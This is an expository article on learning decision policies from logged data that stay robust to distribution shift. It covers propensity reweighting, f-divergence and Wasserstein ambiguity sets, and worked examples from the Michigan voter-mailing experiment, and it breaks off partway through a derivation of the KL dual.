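# Distributionally Robust Policy Learning from Logged Data: f-Divergence Balls, Worst-Case Value and Density-Ratio Reweighting

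## Learning a policy from logged data when the environment changes

Distributionally robust policy learning is a way of choosing a decision rule from past records when the rule will be used in a setting that may differ from the one that produced them. The records might show which offers a firm sent to each customer and who bought, or which drug each hospital patient received and how the patient fared. Ordinary policy learning picks the rule with the highest average outcome, assuming that future customers or patients will resemble past ones. The robust version instead considers every distribution of people and outcomes within a fixed distance of the one behind the records, called the ambiguity set, and picks the rule with the highest worst-case average outcome over that set.

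The formulation comes from *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits*, a 2020 conference paper by Nian Si, Fan Zhang, Zhengyuan Zhou and Jose Blanchet. They believed it was the first for records that show only the outcome of the action taken, though they acknowledge that Faury and colleagues (2019) studied a similar setting, using an estimator that does not converge to the right value. The 2023 journal version, *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, added a guarantee for the learned policy, where the conference paper had offered heuristics.

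### The records and what is missing from them

Before the August 2006 primary election in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer mailed letters to registered voters to test whether social pressure raises turnout (*Social Pressure And Voter Turnout*, 2008). It raised turnout substantially when the letter said that the recipient's household or neighbours would be told who had voted. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the journal paper, uses data on 180,002 voters from that experiment, each from a different household, to study which voter should get which letter.

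A voter's *context* $X$ consists of ten recorded characteristics: year of birth, sex, household size, city, and whether the person voted in each of six earlier elections. The *action* $A$ is one of five options for the household: no letter, a letter about civic duty, a letter saying that researchers would observe whether the recipient voted, a letter listing the household's own voting history, or a letter listing the neighbours' history as well. The *reward* $Y$ is 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus a cost that ranges from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the neighbours letter. Blanchet and colleagues introduced the costs because the neighbours letter would otherwise be the best choice for the whole population, and there would be no reason to personalise.

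The logged data are $n$ independent triples $(X_i, A_i, Y_i)$ of this kind. Each voter has five *potential outcomes* $Y(a)$, the rewards that each action would have produced, but the log contains only the one for the action taken, $Y = Y(A)$. If a person got no letter and stayed at home, we cannot tell from the log whether they would have voted after a neighbours letter. $P$ denotes the joint distribution of the context and all the potential outcomes.

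The *logging policy* is the rule that chose the logged actions. Its probability of action $a$ in context $x$ is the *propensity* $\pi_0(a \mid x)$. In Michigan the experimenters drew actions at random, with probability 10/18 for no letter and 2/18 for each of the four letters, whatever the context. A new policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every context, and its *policy value* is the expected reward if it chose every action:

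$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,Y(\pi(X))\,\big].$$

Learning means searching a *policy class* $\Pi$, the set of rules the decision maker is willing to use, for one with high value. For the voters, Blanchet and colleagues search decision trees with two levels of yes-or-no questions. A bank or hospital might accept a similar restriction because its staff must be able to read the rule.

### Three assumptions about the log

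*Unconfoundedness* requires the potential outcomes to be independent of the logged action given the context. Randomisation ensures this in Michigan. If campaign volunteers had instead sent the neighbours letter mostly to households they judged unlikely to vote, without recording that judgement, low turnout among the recipients would reflect both the volunteers' choice of households and the effect of the letter. More data of the same kind would not separate the two.

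*Overlap* requires $\pi_0(a \mid x) \ge \eta$ for some $\eta > 0$, for every action and context. If the logging policy had never sent a neighbours letter to anyone under 25, the log would hold no evidence about a policy that does. Where propensities are positive but tiny, each relevant record must represent many people, so estimates vary widely. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) notes that evaluating one fixed policy requires only the weaker condition that the logging policy give positive probability to every action the new policy might take. Searching over a class of policies requires this for every policy in the class.

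*Bounded rewards*, $0 \le Y(a) \le M$, is the mildest of the three assumptions. Without a bound, one extreme reward multiplied by a large weight can dominate an estimate, and if the lower tail is heavy enough, the worst case over nearby distributions can be minus infinity. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) assume the bound for convenience in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* and say that sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails thin out at least as fast as a normal distribution's, would also suffice. The lower limit of zero is only a convention, because a constant can be added to every reward. For example, the voting rewards, net of costs, run from −0.38 to 0.70, and adding 0.38 to each puts them in range.

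### Reweighting by propensity

The log over-represents the actions that the logging policy favoured. Dividing by the propensity corrects for this:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(X)=A\}\,Y}{\pi_0(A \mid X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\pi(X))\,\big].$$

The proof takes three steps. Only records with $A = \pi(X)$ contribute, and for those $Y = Y(\pi(X))$ and the denominator is $\pi_0(\pi(X) \mid X)$. Now fix the context. By unconfoundedness the expectation of the product splits into a product of expectations:

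$$\frac{\Pr\big(A=\pi(X) \mid X\big)\;\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\pi(X)) \mid X\big]}{\pi_0(\pi(X) \mid X)}.$$

The probability in the numerator equals the propensity in the denominator, and overlap keeps it away from zero, so the two cancel. Averaging what remains over contexts gives the policy value. Si and colleagues prove the identity for any function of the reward. They need this generality because the worst-case calculation averages an exponential of the reward.

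The inverse-propensity estimator replaces the expectation with a sample average. We illustrate it with six invented records. We leave out costs, so $Y$ is whether the person voted in 2006. The policy we evaluate sends the neighbours letter to people who did not vote in the 2004 primary and nothing to people who did.

| Record | Voted in 2004 | Logged action | Propensity | $Y$ | Policy's action | Weight |
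|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no letter | 5/9 | 1 | no letter | 1.8 |
| 2 | yes | no letter | 5/9 | 0 | no letter | 1.8 |
| 3 | yes | civic duty | 1/9 | 1 | no letter | 0 |
| 4 | no | no letter | 5/9 | 0 | neighbours | 0 |
| 5 | no | neighbours | 1/9 | 1 | neighbours | 9 |
| 6 | no | no letter | 5/9 | 0 | neighbours | 0 |

Three records match the policy, and two of those three people voted. The raw average of 2/3 is a poor estimate all the same, because past voters match the policy five times as often as past non-voters and so count too heavily. The inverse-propensity estimate is

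$$\frac{1.8\cdot 1 + 1.8\cdot 0 + 9\cdot 1}{6} = \frac{10.8}{6} = 1.8,$$

a turnout of 180 per cent. Had record 5 fallen on some other action, the estimate would have been 0.3. Over repeated samples such errors average out, which is all that the identity promises.

The weights themselves reveal the trouble. Their average has expectation 1, by the same identity with $Y$ set to 1, yet here it is 12.6/6 = 2.1. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights in place of $n$:

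$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(X_i)=A_i\}}{\pi_0(A_i \mid X_i)}.$$

In the example this gives 10.8/12.6, or about 0.86. The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it cannot leave their range. Adding a constant to every reward also raises it by exactly that constant, whereas adding 1 to each $Y$ raises the plain estimate from 1.8 to 3.9.

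These defects do more damage in learning than in evaluation, because a search over policies will favour those whose estimated values the defects inflate. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* and give a simple example. Restated in terms of rewards, it has $k$ contexts and $k$ actions, a logging policy that picks uniformly at random, and a reward of 2 for the one right action and 1 for any other. If every context in the sample is distinct, some policy agrees with every logged action. Under that policy each record has weight $k$, so the plain estimate of its value is at least $k$, although no policy's true value exceeds 2. Self-normalisation keeps the estimate between 1 and 2.

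This fix introduces some bias in small samples, which vanishes as $n$ grows. It is also incomplete. If a policy matches only one record and that record happens to have a high reward, the policy still gets that reward as its estimated value.

### Adding an outcome model

Another route is to predict the reward. Fit a model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ of the mean reward for each context and action, then average its predictions for the actions the policy would take. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. It has low variance, but an inaccurate model makes it biased, and the model tends to fit best where the logging policy put most of its records, which may not be where the new policy acts. The *doubly robust* score starts from the prediction and uses the propensity weight to correct the model's error on the records that match:

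$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(X_i,\pi(X_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(X_i)=A_i\}}{\hat\pi_0(A_i \mid X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)\right].$$

The hat on $\hat\pi_0$ indicates that the propensities may have been estimated. Suppose that a model fitted on other data predicts turnout of 0.5 for past voters without a letter and 0.4 for past non-voters with a neighbours letter. The predictions for the six records average 0.45. The corrections are 0.9, −0.9 and 5.4. Their sum divided by six is 0.9, which brings the estimate to 1.35. This is lower than 1.8 but still impossible for a turnout, because the correction for record 5 still has a weight of 9.

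The benefit of the outcome model is clearest in the bias of the doubly robust score. Let $\Delta$ be the model's error and $\varrho$ the true propensity divided by the estimated one. Dudík and colleagues show that, for a fixed logging policy, the bias is the absolute value of the average of $(1-\varrho)\Delta$ over the contexts and actions of the new policy. The bias is therefore zero if either the outcome model or the estimated propensities are exact. If the model is off by 0.1 everywhere, $\varrho$ is 0.9 and the mean reward is 0.5, the bias is 0.1 for the direct method, 0.05 for inverse-propensity weighting and 0.01 for the doubly robust score.

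Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into logged data by hiding every label except the one for a randomly chosen action. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The other two were unbiased, as expected when the propensities are known, and the doubly robust score had the smaller root-mean-squared error of these.

### Three ways in which deployment can differ from the log

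All of these estimators answer a question about $P$, the distribution behind the log. The probability of a logged record factors into three parts,

$$P(x)\;\pi_0(a \mid x)\;P(y \mid x,a),$$

and deployment can change each of them. Replacing $\pi_0$ by $\pi$ changes the middle factor. That mismatch is of the decision maker's own making, both policies are known or can be estimated, and propensity weights correct it. Dudík and colleagues assume that nothing else changes.

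The environment determines the other two factors. The joint distribution of the context and all potential outcomes is $P(X)\,P(Y(1),\dots,Y(d) \mid X)$, or $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ for short. In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. In *concept shift*, which most of these papers call concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes.

Suppose half the voters in the logged cities are young, and that under some policy 20 per cent of the young and 40 per cent of the old turn out. The policy's value, before costs, is 0.30. Under covariate shift, the mix of voters changes but each group behaves as before. In a university town where 80 per cent of voters are young, for example, the value falls to 0.24. Under concept shift, the same kind of voter responds differently. In a city with the original age mix where neighbours hardly know one another, the neighbours letter has less force, so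 only 30 per cent of the old turn out and the value is 0.25. Blanchet and colleagues give a commercial example. Young, well-educated customers in the United States may store their data in the cloud, while the same segment in an emerging market with different privacy rules may prefer to buy flash drives.

Covariate shift does not change the best action for a given $x$, so it would be harmless for learning with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class. With limited data, a subgroup that was rare in the log leaves few records from which to learn its best action. The resulting mistakes matter little in the old population but much more where the subgroup is common. A restricted policy class causes a further problem even when every subgroup is well represented. A small tree, for example, must compromise between subgroups, and the best compromise depends on their sizes.

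Whether a difference counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on which variables the log records. Blanchet and colleagues expect concept shift between Michigan cities because occupation and education, which are missing from the dataset, vary between cities and affect how people respond to letters. If $X$ included those variables, some of the same difference would count as covariate shift. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) uses "covariate shift" more broadly, for a change in the joint distribution of context and action, which includes the mismatch between policies.

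Wang and colleagues point out that contexts from the new setting are often available before deployment, so the decision maker can estimate a covariate shift and correct for it with density ratios. A list of registered voters in the new city would be enough. Concept shift cannot be observed until somebody has acted in the new setting and seen the results, so the argument for guarding against a worst case is strongest there.

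Doubly robust estimation does not help with either shift. It tolerates error in one of two models, the reward model or the propensity model, but assumes that the environment stays fixed. Even with unlimited data and perfect versions of both models, it returns the exact value of the policy in the old cities. A *distributionally robust* guarantee covers a whole set of distributions around $P$. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) combine the two properties in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, and Wang and colleagues do so for concept shift. Combining them takes extra work because the doubly robust score estimates an average under $P$, whereas the robust value is an average under a worst-case distribution that has to be found first.

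## The f-divergence ball and the distribution at its centre

The worst case is taken over a set of distributions, which must be wide enough to include the change that deployment brings but not so wide that every policy looks worthless. An f-divergence limits this set through the *density ratio* $L = dQ/dP$, which is how many times as common each combination of context and potential outcomes is under a candidate distribution $Q$ as under $P$. In the university town described above, where 80 per cent of voters are young instead of half, $L$ is 1.6 for a young voter and 0.4 for an old one.

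### From density ratios to a distance

Let $f$ be a convex function on the non-negative numbers with $f(1)=0$. The f-divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(L)\big].$$

It is zero when $Q = P$, because the ratio is then 1 everywhere, and convexity keeps it from going negative. The formula makes sense only if $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$. This means that $Q$ gives zero probability to everything to which $P$ gives zero probability. For any other $Q$ the divergence is infinite by convention. The ambiguity set is the ball of radius $\delta$, and the robust value is the lowest policy value inside it:

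$$\mathcal{U}(\delta) = \{Q \ll P : D_f(Q\,\|\,P) \le \delta\}, \qquad V_\delta(\pi) = \inf_{Q \in\, \mathcal{U}(\delta)} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\big].$$

"Ball" is a loose word here, since the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ generally differs from that of $P$ from $Q$.

The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$. The last two terms average to zero because $L$ averages 1, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_P[L \log L]$. Blanchet and colleagues extend their method from KL to the Cressie-Read family,

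$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}, \qquad k > 1,$$

which approaches KL as $k$ falls to 1. At $k=2$ it is $(t-1)^2/2$, a chi-squared divergence. Some authors omit the factor of one half, so a radius of 0.1 in one paper can be the same as 0.2 in another.

Every member of the family has second derivative 1 at $t=1$, so they all give nearly the same divergence for small changes. They differ in how heavily they penalise large ratios. The table shows the penalty for a tenfold ratio and the highest probability a one-in-a-hundred event can have within a ball of radius 0.2.

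| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $f(10)$ | Highest probability of a 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t - t + 1$ | 14.0 | 12.2% |
| Chi-squared ($k=2$) | $(t-1)^2/2$ | 40.5 | 7.3% |
| Cressie-Read, $k=3$ | $(t^3-3t+2)/6$ | 162 | 5.1% |
| Cap at 5 | 0 up to 5, infinite beyond | infinite | 5% |

KL therefore allows rare groups to become common more readily than the other divergences here. A decision maker who thinks such increases are implausible could use a divergence with a higher power.

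The last row is a limiting case in which $f$ is zero for ratios up to a cap $1/\beta$ and infinite for larger ones. The size of the ball then no longer depends on the radius, only on $\beta$. The average reward is lowest when $Q$ puts the largest allowed weight, $1/\beta$, on the fraction $\beta$ of people with the lowest rewards and weight zero on everyone else. The worst-case value is thus the average of the lowest fraction $\beta$ of rewards, known in finance as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). In this case, the new population could be any group that makes up at least a fraction $\beta$ of the old one.

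### The ball as a set of weights

Averaging a reward under $Q$ is the same as averaging $L$ times the reward under $P$. The search over distributions is therefore a search over weights:

$$V_\delta(\pi) = \inf_{L \ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[L\,Y(\pi(X))\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_P[L] = 1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)] \le \delta\Big\}.$$

The first constraint makes $Q$ a probability distribution, and the second keeps it inside the ball. The objective is linear in $L$ and the constraints are convex. For KL, this structure reduces the problem to a search over a single number, as the next section shows.

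The two shifts from the voting example show what the radius measures. Moving to the university town has a KL divergence of

$$0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.193$$

and lowers turnout from 30 to 24 per cent. In the city where turnout among the old falls from 40 to 30 per cent, the weights are 0.75 for old people who vote, 1.17 for old people who do not, and 1 for the young. That shift has a divergence of only 0.011, yet overall turnout falls almost as far, to 25 per cent. The divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, whatever the effect on the policy.

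A ball of radius 0.2 contains both cities, and also some much worse distributions. With a binary reward, the worst case gives one weight to everyone who would vote and another to everyone who would not. Replacing varied weights within either group by their average leaves turnout unchanged and, by convexity, cannot raise the divergence. The problem is then to find the lowest turnout $q$ for which

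$$q\log\frac{q}{0.3} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.7} \le 0.2,$$

and the answer is about 5 per cent. A radius chosen to cover a change in the age mix therefore also guards against a collapse in turnout within every age group. A ratio cap of 5 is harsher still in this example, although it was the strictest about rare events. It lets a fifth of the population stand for the whole, and non-voters make up far more than a fifth, so the worst-case turnout is zero.

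### The true distribution or the empirical one

Blanchet and colleagues centre the ball on the true distribution $P$. The robust value is then a fixed but unknown number, like the ordinary policy value, and they estimate it from the log. A common alternative centres the ball on the *empirical distribution*, which puts mass $1/n$ on each of $n$ observed records. Because $Q$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to this centre, it can only reweight those records.

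Suppose first that the reward of interest is visible in every record. If $Q$ gives mass $q_i$ to record $i$, the density ratio is $nq_i$ and the KL divergence is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i \log(nq_i) = \log n + \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\log q_i.$$

The last sum is never positive, and it is zero when all the mass is on one record. Putting all the mass on one record therefore gives a KL divergence of $\log n$ from equal weights, the largest for any reweighting. Once the radius reaches $\log n$, the ball contains every reweighting and the worst case is the smallest observed reward. For 1,000 records, this happens at a radius of 6.9 under KL and 499.5 under the chi-squared function with $k=2$.

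The worst-case value collapses to the smallest reward at a smaller radius when many records share that reward. If $m$ of the $n$ records do, the uniform distribution over those $m$ has a KL divergence of only $\log(n/m)$ from the empirical distribution. At a turnout of 30 per cent, 70 per cent of the rewards are zero, so a KL radius of $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$ is enough to reduce the worst-case value to zero, however many records there are.

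### Which empirical distribution a log provides

Logged data complicate the choice of centre because the robust value concerns the distribution of $Y(\pi(X))$, which can be estimated from the log only after reweighting by propensity. The robust value also depends on whether the weights are applied to the centre of the ball or to the rewards.

Blanchet and colleagues apply the weights to the distribution at the centre of the ball. Their estimator is equivalent to giving each observed reward $Y_i$ the self-normalised mass $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ and then drawing the KL ball around that weighted distribution. As the number of logged records grows, the weighted distribution approaches that of $Y(\pi(X))$ under $P$. In the example with six records, the three that match the policy have weights 1.8, 1.8 and 9 and rewards 1, 0 and 1. The centre therefore puts mass 6/7 on a reward of 1 and 1/7 on a reward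 of 0. The ordinary estimate is 0.86, and the worst-case value over a KL ball of radius 0.2 is about 0.60.

The other construction, which Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use, multiplies first. Each record contributes its outcome times its propensity weight, clipped at a maximum, and the ball surrounds the equally weighted log. They work with costs. In terms of rewards, and without clipping, the worst-case value is

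$$\inf_q \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, w_i Y_i \;:\; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\log(nq_i) \le \delta\Big\}.$$

The objective now includes the records whose actions do not match the policy, each with a value of zero. Shifting mass towards them lowers the objective even if no reward has changed. Doing so amounts to assuming that the logging policy chose the matching actions less often than it did, while the weights still divide by the original propensities. No change in the environment could have that effect, because the logging policy ran before deployment and its probabilities are known.

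A small example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the reward is always 1, the logging policy picks each of two actions with probability 1/2, and the new policy always takes the first. Every distribution in the ball around $P$ also gives a reward of 1, so the true robust value is 1 at any radius. Under the second construction, a record is worth 2 if its logged action matches the new policy's and 0 otherwise, each with probability 1/2. At a KL radius of 0.2, the share of matching records can fall from 0.5 to 0.195, so the worst-case value is $2 \times 0.195 \approx 0.39$. If the outcome were a cost of 1 instead, the worst-case cost would be 1.61.

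The worst case is more severe for actions that are rare in the log. A policy that sends every Michigan voter the neighbours letter matches a ninth of the records, and a distribution that excludes them all has a divergence of only $\log(9/8) \approx 0.118$ from the centre. A ball of radius 0.2 contains that distribution, so the policy's worst-case value is zero, even in a population where everybody votes.

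### Does the aim of guarding against sampling error answer the objection?

The test case shows why Blanchet and colleagues call Faury's estimator inconsistent. As the log grows, the estimate tends to 0.39 instead of the correct value, 1. Faury and colleagues, however, were addressing the *optimizer's curse* rather than estimating a value under shift. The curse is the disappointment that follows when a search picks a policy because its estimate happened to be too favourable. For any fixed policy, the ordinary estimate understates the true cost about half the time. They wanted a figure that the true cost would exceed only with a small, chosen probability.

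To get a confidence bound, they let the radius shrink as the number of records, $n$, grows. Their theoretical guarantee uses a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by $n$, which is $3.84/n$ at the 95 per cent level. If exactly half the records match in the test case, the KL version gives about 0.91 with 1,000 records and 0.99 with 100,000, and it approaches 1 as $n$ increases. When clipping has an effect, the limit is instead the value computed with clipped weights. The objection of Blanchet and colleagues is therefore correct for a fixed radius, and the shrinking radius answers it only for someone who expects no shift. Using the same construction with the radius fixed at 0.2 to model a new city gives the wrong number.

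The guarantee holds for each fixed policy separately, but the optimizer's curse concerns the policy that the search selects. Faury and colleagues note that the stronger guarantee this requires is available for f-divergence balls only if the data distribution has finite support. In their experiments, they chose the tuning parameters by cross-validation, so the radius there controls how cautious the method is but does not correspond to a stated probability that the guarantee holds.

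Those experiments suggest that the caution helps. Faury and colleagues turned four datasets, in which each item can have several labels, into logged data, using a classifier trained on 5 per cent of the training data as the logging policy. They compared their adaptive KL method with POEM, an earlier method by Swaminathan and Joachims that penalises policies whose estimates have high variance. The KL method made fewer labelling errors on three of the four datasets. Its largest gain was on a set of news topics, with 0.783 wrong labels per item against POEM's 0.918. On the fourth dataset it was slightly worse, with 4.553 against 4.535. On the two datasets where they varied the size of the log, the KL method's advantage appeared in small logs and faded in large ones, as one would expect of protection against sampling error. The experiments included no shift between training and test data.

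### A radius that shrinks and a radius that stays

In *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019) use the fact that the propensity weights have expectation 1 to bound sampling error without distorting the logging mechanism. They consider every distribution $Q$ over pairs of weight and reward that satisfies $\mathbb{E}_Q[w]=1$. A candidate policy value $v$ stays in the confidence interval if one of these distributions has $\mathbb{E}_Q[wY]=v$ and makes the observed log nearly as likely as the best-fitting one does. The permitted gap in log-likelihood is half a chi-squared quantile, or 1.92 at the 95 per cent level.

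The lower end of this interval is a worst case over a KL ball, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q\big) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log(nq_i) \;\le\; \frac{1.92}{n} + \text{the same divergence for the best-fitting } Q,$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution. In the direction used so far, $Q$ may drop a record but may not add a new one. Here dropping a record makes the divergence infinite, while adding unseen outcomes has a finite cost. Karampatziakis and colleagues show that the worst case uses at most one extra point, with a reward of zero and either the smallest or the largest possible weight. Its mass is of order $1/n$.

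In the test case, with 1,000 records, half of them matching, the constraint on the average weight prevents $Q$ from making matching records less probable. $Q$ can lower the value only by assigning a small probability to matching records with zero reward that were not observed. The lower bound is $e^{-1.92/500} \approx 0.996$, compared with 0.91 from Faury's construction. Part of that gap comes from Faury's larger radius, but halving the radius would raise 0.91 only to 0.94.

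Karampatziakis and colleagues checked the intervals on 40 classification datasets converted to logged data, with 60 repetitions of each. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true policy value 97.5 per cent of the time. Intervals based on a normal approximation were about as wide but contained it only 91.2 per cent of the time. Intervals based on a binomial approximation contained it 99.6 per cent of the time but were typically 2.9 times as wide.

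They also learned policies by maximising the lower bound and compared them with a strong baseline's policies under seven schemes for choosing the logged actions. In six schemes, the lower-bound policies won on more datasets than they lost. In one of these six, they won on 21, lost on 1 and tied on 18. In the seventh scheme, they won on 4 and lost on 10. Being cautious about sampling error therefore usually improved the learned policy.

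All of these radii shrink in proportion to $1/n$. For the 180,002 Michigan voters, $1.92/n$ is about 0.00001, and it would equal 0.2 only for a log of about ten records. When Blanchet and colleagues fix $\delta$ at 0.2, they are modelling a difference between the old environment and the new one, which does not depend on the number of old records. More data then bring the estimate closer to $V_\delta(\pi)$ but do not shrink the ball.

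The two uses are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. Blanchet and colleagues observe that much of the literature on distributionally robust optimisation uses the method to guard against overfitting rather than shift. A confidence bound computed from all the Michigan records would be very close to the ordinary estimate and would offer almost no protection in a city where people respond differently. A fixed radius does not remove sampling error, because the robust value is also an estimate. To protect against both shift and sampling error, an analyst has to estimate the robust value and then put a confidence bound around it.

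### Outcomes that the ball leaves out

Every ball defined above requires $Q \ll P$, so an outcome with zero probability under $P$ has zero probability under every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius. If no customer in the old market could cost the firm more than 10 dollars, the worst case includes no customer who costs it 20. The same limit applies to contexts. The Michigan data record each voter's city, so a new population that includes a city missing from the old one is at infinite divergence from it unless the analyst removes city from the context. Blanchet and colleagues had to group variables such as year of birth before measuring the divergence between sets of cities, because it might otherwise have been infinite.

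Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, make this their main argument against KL. In one of their examples, the age distributions of two groups of patients differ only at ages 55 and 60, but the KL divergence is infinite because the supports differ. In another, two distributions of patients' risk scores both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original, although one resembles the original and the other has fewer high-risk patients, which makes the task easier. KL does not distinguish between them because it ignores the distance between scores.

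They use the *Wasserstein distance* instead. If $P$ is a heap of earth and $Q$ the shape it should take, the distance is the cost of the cheapest way to move the earth. With squared distance as the cost,

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\sigma}\big[(x-z)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all joint distributions whose first marginal is $P$ and whose second is $Q$. Moving every patient from age 55 to 56 gives a distance of 1, and moving them all to 60 gives 25. Under KL both moves are infinitely far. In the example with the risk scores, the distribution that resembles the original is at a distance of 1.42 and the easier one at 2.07.

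The price is a harder calculation that needs more knowledge. For a cost function $c$ and a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $P$, the worst-case average cost is

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z}\big(c(z) - \lambda(x-z)^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Each point $x$ moves to wherever the loss is highest after subtracting $\lambda$ times the squared distance moved. The analyst must therefore know the loss at unobserved points. Shen and colleagues assume that the loss is a known function of something measurable, such as blood pressure after treatment. Without such a function, the analyst can assign the highest possible loss to every unseen outcome. The answer also depends on the units the analyst chooses, such as how many years of age count as much as one step in a patient's level of consciousness, whereas an f-divergence is unaffected by changes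 of scale.

For each observed context, the inner maximisation runs over all possible contexts. Shen and colleagues solve it as a linear program when there are few contexts. For larger problems, they replace the maximum with a smooth approximation and estimate its gradient from random samples of contexts. The amount of computation this requires does not grow with the number of contexts.

Their error bound shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ and, unlike an earlier bound for KL, does not get worse as the radius becomes small. It requires a finite, known list of contexts, each with a positive probability in the original population. This assumption removes part of the distance's advantage, because a distribution over the listed contexts cannot include one that was impossible before. The distance still protects against contexts that are missing from the sample by chance, and against new outcomes. With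 100 equally common contexts, two actions each logged half the time and a binary outcome, the 95 per cent guarantee requires at least about 774,000 records, and even then it allows an error of about 15 per cent of the largest possible loss.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on the International Stroke Trial, which recorded the treatment and later condition of 19,435 patients. They compared giving both aspirin and heparin with giving neither, and calculated a cost from events recorded at 14 days. To create a shift, they removed half of the patients who were not fully conscious from the training data. A policy that chose at random had an average cost of 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. To get a starting radius, they measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.03 between two parts of the training set. The same approach can fail with KL, because a context that appears in only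 one part makes the divergence infinite.

| Method | Radii | Worst-case cost of the random policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.30, 0.374, 0.74 |
| Wasserstein, observed contexts only | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.53, 0.61, 0.79 |
| Wasserstein, smooth approximation | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.59, 0.76, 1.05 |

Shen and colleagues stress that all the Wasserstein figures lie above the test cost of 0.38, while the KL figures at the two smaller radii lie below it. But the radii of the two methods are not comparable, and the KL figure at 0.1 is only 0.006 too low. A slightly larger KL radius would have given a valid bound much tighter than 0.53. A KL ball can also contain this kind of shift, because removing half of a group leaves the other half in the data. The trial therefore shows that the Wasserstein method can be run on real records and gives a valid but rather loose bound. It does not test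 the method on new contexts or outcomes, where the method should have an advantage over KL.

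## The worst-case objective and how it is computed

With the ball fixed, robust policy learning looks for the policy whose lowest value over the ball is highest:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; V_\delta(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\inf_{Q\in\,\mathcal U(\delta)}\mathbb E_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\big].$$

The order of the two operations matters because each policy has its own worst distribution. For example, a policy that relies on the neighbours letter does worst where people do not care what their neighbours think, while one that sends no letters does worst where few people vote unprompted. If the deployment distribution lies in the ball, a policy's value there is at least $V_\delta(\pi)$. The robust optimum is the policy that maximizes this lower bound. A policy's *robust regret* is the highest robust value in the policy class minus the policy's own robust value.

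Much of the theory is about losses instead of rewards. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, minimise the worst-case risk, which is the largest average loss over an f-divergence ball. If the loss is $M - Y$, where $M$ is the largest possible reward, the worst-case risk is $M - V_\delta(\pi)$. Minimising it maximises the robust value, so results about losses carry over to rewards with a change of sign.

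### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $Z = Y(\pi(X))$. The minimum is over density ratios $L$, which can take a different value for every combination of context and potential outcomes, so the problem may have infinitely many unknowns. Under KL, it reduces to a problem with one unknown. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) derives this reduction for the highest expected cost, and the steps for the lowest expected reward are nearly the same.

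Start by attaching a price $\alpha > 0$ to the divergence. Among ratios with $\mathbb E_P[L]=1$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathbb E_P[LZ] + \alpha\big(\mathbb E_P[L\log L]-\delta\big).$$

For any ratio inside the ball the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at most $\mathbb E_P[LZ]$. To minimise it, consider the candidate

$$L_\alpha = \frac{e^{-Z/\alpha}}{\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}]}.$$

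Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $Z = -\alpha\log L_\alpha - \alpha\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}]$. Substitute this for $Z$ in the Lagrangian and use $\mathbb E_P[L]=1$:

$$-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Z/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb E_P\Big[L\log\frac{L}{L_\alpha}\Big].$$

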